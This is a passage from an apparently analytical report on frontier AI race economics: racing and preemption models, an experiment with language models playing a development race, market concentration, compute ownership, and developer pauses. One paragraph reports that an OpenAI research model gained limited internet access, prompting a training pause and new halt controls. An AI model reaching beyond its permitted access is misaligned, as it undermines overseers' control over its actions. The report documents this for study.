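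In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, every active firm advances at the same speed, and only the leader's technology creates danger. A third firm affects the outcome only by changing when firms are willing to stop. It doesn't speed up the frontier or make any given level of technology more dangerous.

### Does a larger disaster restrain firms?

In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, greater danger usually makes firms more cautious. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a model whose first version dates from December 2025, reaches a different conclusion. Two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to do so wins the entire prize V if the system turns out to be safe. If it isn't, both suffer a loss of D. With a sunk cost of I and a probability q that the system is safe, the payoffs are

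first to deploy: qV − (1 − q)D − I

second: −(1 − q)D.

The expected loss from a disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Being first is better whenever qV exceeds I, no matter how large D is.

For example, suppose that the sunk cost is 1, the system is safe with a probability of 80%, and each player loses 10 in a disaster. The players deploy as soon as the prize is worth 1.25, but even the winner has an expected loss until the prize reaches 3.75, and the two players together have one until it reaches 6.25. They would still deploy at 1.25 if the loss from a disaster were ten times as large. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region".

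This result depends on what happens if a player holds back. Tan assumes that the other player deploys the same system instead, with the same chance of disaster, so holding back can't make anybody safer. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops at the upper bound causes its rival to stop too, so the disaster risk still affects the firm's decision. Tan's assumption fits a race in which a rival is about to deploy whatever happens, but it fits less well when the rival can see the restraint and has its own reasons to hold back. Tan acknowledges this difference from a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players who have not yet started racing can cooperate if the potential disaster is severe enough.

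In Tan's model, the project's value changes randomly, as in real options theory, but Tan derives the triggers by comparing payoffs at a single moment. The model therefore doesn't calculate what the players could gain by waiting for further safety research.

The model has only two players. Tan expects the loss to cancel with more players too, but leaves the formal analysis for later work. If that is right, adding a third player in the winner-takes-all case would leave the trigger at 1.25. It would raise the level at which deployment benefits the players as a group from 6.25 to 8.75, because one more player could be harmed. Adding the second player would then account for all the harm that competition does to the timing of deployment.

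Greater danger can also prolong the race. Fudenberg and Koh briefly consider a disaster risk that continues after firms have stopped. The only drawback of going further is then the increase in this permanent hazard. Suppose the next step adds one percentage point to the annual hazard, and the discount rate is 4%. For a firm that already faces a hazard of 1% a year, the step lowers the value of future profits by about a sixth. At an existing hazard of 10% a year, the reduction is only about a fifteenth, because the firm already has a shorter expected future.

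### An experiment with language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play a simple race in groups of two to five. In each round, players choose either safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moves them forward 1.5 steps. The race lasts at least five rounds, then has a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player furthest ahead wins a prize of 100 but may lose everything it has earned. The chance of that loss rises with the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

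Unsafe choices did not consistently become more or less common as groups grew from three players to five, and the pattern differed between language models. In two-player races, the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people in an earlier study. Differences this large could easily hide a moderate effect of group size. The larger groups played only 180 races in the main comparison, and Pham and colleagues describe these results as exploratory.

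It is also unclear how well the players understood the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time.

Even with better players, this experiment would not test the theories of shared disaster, because only the winner can lose its earnings. A player that holds back or falls behind is safe no matter how recklessly the others behave, so the players have no common interest in stopping.

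## How many frontier AI developers are there, and what does the count imply for delay?

The race models take the number of developers as given. In late 2026, a reasonable count could be two, three, five or eight, depending on which decision the count is for.

### Who has the strongest models

The current Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, was launched in October and combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, leads with 65 points (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is second with about 62, five more than its predecessor (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Neon is third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release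 cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 46 points in late October.

The ranking depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and law. Even within the October index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Moonshot each placed first on at least one of the nine tests.

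The lead also changes often. In January 2026, OpenAI was one point ahead of Anthropic and two ahead of Google on Artificial Analysis' benchmark (The Decoder, *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked*). Google then took first place with Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Gemini Takes the Lead*. By September, Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first in Artificial Analysis' ranking. Anthropic led by a point on 27 October, but Google overtook it the next day with Gemini 4 Carbon, which only selected users could try at first (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Google then held first place for less than three weeks.

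The same three companies do not always lead. Google's chief executive had promised a new flagship model for June, but it had not appeared by early September. By then the company's best model ranked tenth, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). That same week, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Meta third among companies and Google seventh, behind SpaceXAI, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, Z.ai. Four weeks later Google matched OpenAI's best model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

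A count of three leaves out companies that could be among the leaders a month later. Computing power is a steadier guide to which companies those might be. The research group Epoch AI believes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI had the most computing power in 2025 and 2026 (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

### How far behind the others are

Moonshot publishes its models' weights, the trained numbers needed to run or modify a model. For each leading open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a proprietary model had first reached the same score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure. Amazon's Ergo, which had the highest score among American open-weight models, was 177 days behind.

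Averages over longer periods give a wider gap. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The lag also depends on the skill. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models trail by six to seven months in cybersecurity.

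These figures seem to conflict with Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which concluded that the distance between top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Part of the difference is the unit, since a gap of a few points can take months to close. The size of the gap also depends on the tests. When Artificial Analysis replaced its index, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12. The new index has harder tests and keeps more of the questions private, and either change could explain the increase.

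All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real lead could be longer.

### Counting firms of unequal size

A simple count gives a tiny firm the same weight as the market leader. The effective number of firms corrects for this. It is the inverse of the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of squared market shares. If three firms have 30% of a market each and ten others have 1% each, the index is 0.271 and the effective number is about 3.7, so the ten small firms together add only about 0.7 to the count.

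AI revenue is similarly uneven. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If OpenAI and Anthropic were equal in size and these eight companies made up the whole market, the effective number would be 2.4. (The true figure is different because Google, Meta and others also sell AI.)

The effective number of developers is a suitable measure for assessing market power but not the risk of a disaster, because a company with 1% of the revenue hardly affects it but could still build a dangerous system. It is also a poor guide to preemption, which depends on who could invest next, regardless of their current sales.

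### Computing capacity

Adding computing capacity is the decision AI companies make that is closest to Grenadier's model. Companies can buy more chips at any time, in amounts that are small compared with the total, and much of the capacity is for rent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies own over 70% of the world's AI computing power. Google has about 25%, Microsoft around 17%, Amazon 12%, Meta 11% and Oracle 5%. Chinese companies together own just over 5%.

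These shares imply an effective number of between seven and eight firms, depending on how the remaining capacity is divided. If firms' plans are fixed and the demand elasticity is 1.5, each new unit of capacity would earn a rent of about 10%, and firms in the round-number example would invest when the price reached about 2.2 times the break-even price. If firms instead react to one another and compete away the whole rent, they would invest at 2.0 times the break-even price. The price at which firms invest in capacity therefore hardly depends on which assumption is right or whether another cloud company enters.

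Volatility matters much more. The round-number example uses 20% a year, which is probably too low for AI. At a 4% discount rate, raising volatility to 50% would increase the uncertainty multiple from 2 to 4.9. With the same 50% volatility and a 15% discount rate, the multiple would be 2.4.

The companies that train AI models often don't own the chips they use. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their computing power. A developer that rents by the month has little sunk cost, and so little reason to wait, but one that signs a contract for many years takes on the sunk cost itself.

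### Large training runs

A developer that wants to train the most capable AI model yet must spend a large amount before it can sell anything. This is closer to the model by Bouis and colleagues, in which each firm makes one large investment. The table shows results from that model using the demand curve from Pindyck's antitrust paper, with β equal to 2. It lists the market size at which the first firm invests, as a multiple of a lone firm's break-even size, and the rent the first firm earns.

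| Potential entrants | First entry, fixed plans | Rent, fixed plans | First entry, firms react | Rent, firms react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 100% | 2.00 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.00 | 51% | 1.29 | 8% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 41% | 1.47 | 3% |
| 4 | 2.00 | 38% | 1.38 | 1% |
| Very many | 2.00 | 36% | 1.41 | 0% |

The first rival has by far the largest effect under either assumption. If firms can react, it removes 92 percentage points of rent and most of the delay beyond break-even. All later entrants together remove the last 8 points, and they make the first firm wait slightly longer than it would with one rival. The first firm's timing therefore depends little on whether the right count is three, if only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can finance such a run, or five, if Meta and SpaceXAI can too.

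It matters much more whether rivals react. AI companies can see each other's products as soon as they come out, so fixed plans seem unrealistic for releasing a model. They are more plausible for training one, because rivals may not learn about a training run until months after it starts.

The model fits the short leads in frontier AI poorly. In the example with three reacting firms, the market has to more than double between the first investment and the second, and the first firm's only reward for moving early is the profit it earns during that time. Google's lead in the autumn lasted less than three weeks. If a period alone in the lead were the only reward, no firm would spend much to get there first.

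One possible explanation is that developers race for something more lasting, such as customers who stay or a model that helps to build the next one. Another is that each model is a small step in a long series, in which case the economic models with small steps apply. With three firms and an elasticity of 1.5, the rent would be 29% under fixed plans. If firms react to each other, it could be anywhere from zero to 200%, the rent of a shared monopoly, although three firms that release new models every few weeks don't look much like a shared monopoly.

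### If governments decide

The number of decision-makers may fall to two, the US and Chinese governments, if governments take control of the largest training runs by licensing or funding them. According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and the closest followers are in China.

A government has a reason to wait that a company lacks, because it counts harm to its own citizens. Suppose that in the earlier example with a harm of 0.5I per unit, half the harm falls abroad. A government that counts only the harm at home would make its firms wait until the price reaches 0.10I, halfway between the competitive trigger of 0.08I and the 0.12I that is best for the world. If the price starts at 0.04I, this policy achieves 96% of the possible gain for the world, compared with 75% without any policy.

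But the delay lasts only if both governments impose it. If just one does, firms in the other country can keep entering at 0.08I, so the price never reaches 0.10I and investment moves abroad instead of waiting. How much can move depends on who has the chips. Chinese companies have about 5% of the world's AI computing power, so they could not quickly replace American investment, although they can also rent capacity abroad. An American rule alone would therefore delay the industry for a while, but a Chinese rule alone would change little.

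The two governments might also race each other, since each would lose if the other got ahead. In the contest example from the race models, two rivals stop sooner than three, so having fewer decision-makers would help here too. Each government would still have to verify that the other had stopped, and a state can hide a project more easily than a company that needs customers.

### What developers have done

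OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*, August 2026). From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

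These pauses show that a leading developer will sometimes stop without waiting for its rivals to do the same. They resemble the option to wait in that OpenAI had learned something bad about its own systems and delayed further work while it dealt with the problem. But the news was about safety rather than demand, and the delay lasted only eleven days, about an eighth of the lag that Raschka measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company can keep its position through such a short pause even if it would lose it in a longer one, so the pauses don't show how much more delay OpenAI would accept.

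OpenAI's main rivals did not slow down. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before the second pause ended, and three more models in the next seven weeks. The timing is probably a coincidence, since Google must have trained the model well before then. By mid-November OpenAI was back in second place, three points behind Anthropic. These events don't show whether OpenAI would have been first without the pauses.

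Companies can release models often and still hesitate for a long time over new data centres, because most of a model's sunk cost comes before its release. Once a company has paid for the chips and the training, it gains little by holding the model back, unless the release itself is dangerous. The pace of releases therefore doesn't prove that waiting has no value in this industry. Measuring the hesitation over data centres would require knowing the returns that companies expected when they ordered the capacity, and those figures are not public.

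Google's lack of a new flagship model is better evidence of what a firm loses by delaying. The company went more than seven months without a new proprietary model above its cheaper Flash class, fell to seventh place and then recovered within four weeks. So a firm that is late does not necessarily lose its chance, which weakens the case for investing early just to keep rivals out. This may not hold for other firms, because Google owns more computing power than any other company.

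### Pausing if others do

In January 2026, Hassabis and Amodei both said they would favour a pause if all their competitors joined. Their statements are consistent with a race in which the danger is large enough for every firm to prefer joint restraint, and are evidence against the view that developers consider the danger too small to be worth any delay. They don't help to choose between the race models, however, because in most of them rivals would gain by slowing down together, including models in which no firm would ever slow down alone. The statements also didn't require either executive to act unless everybody else did.

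The condition is hard to meet partly because it isn't clear who counts as a competitor. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all paused and Moonshot kept its pace, Moonshot would reach their current level in about three months by Raschka's estimate of its lag, or seven months by Epoch AI's long-run average for Chinese models. Catching up could take longer if Chinese developers depend on American progress, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a stronger one. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names a crackdown on distillation as one reason the Chinese lag could grow to nine months.

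Whether a few months are enough depends on how fast the market grows. In the example with harm to outsiders, a planner would wait until demand is 50% higher than the level at which competitive firms invest. If demand grows 2% a year, this takes 20 years, far longer than three companies could wait before others overtook them. If demand doubles every year, it takes seven months. (The seven-month figure only converts a given gap into time, because such growth can't last and the formula for the trigger assumes that growth stays below the discount rate.) With demand doubling every year, the three leaders could provide the whole delay by themselves if Chinese developers are seven months behind, but less than half of it if they are three months behind.
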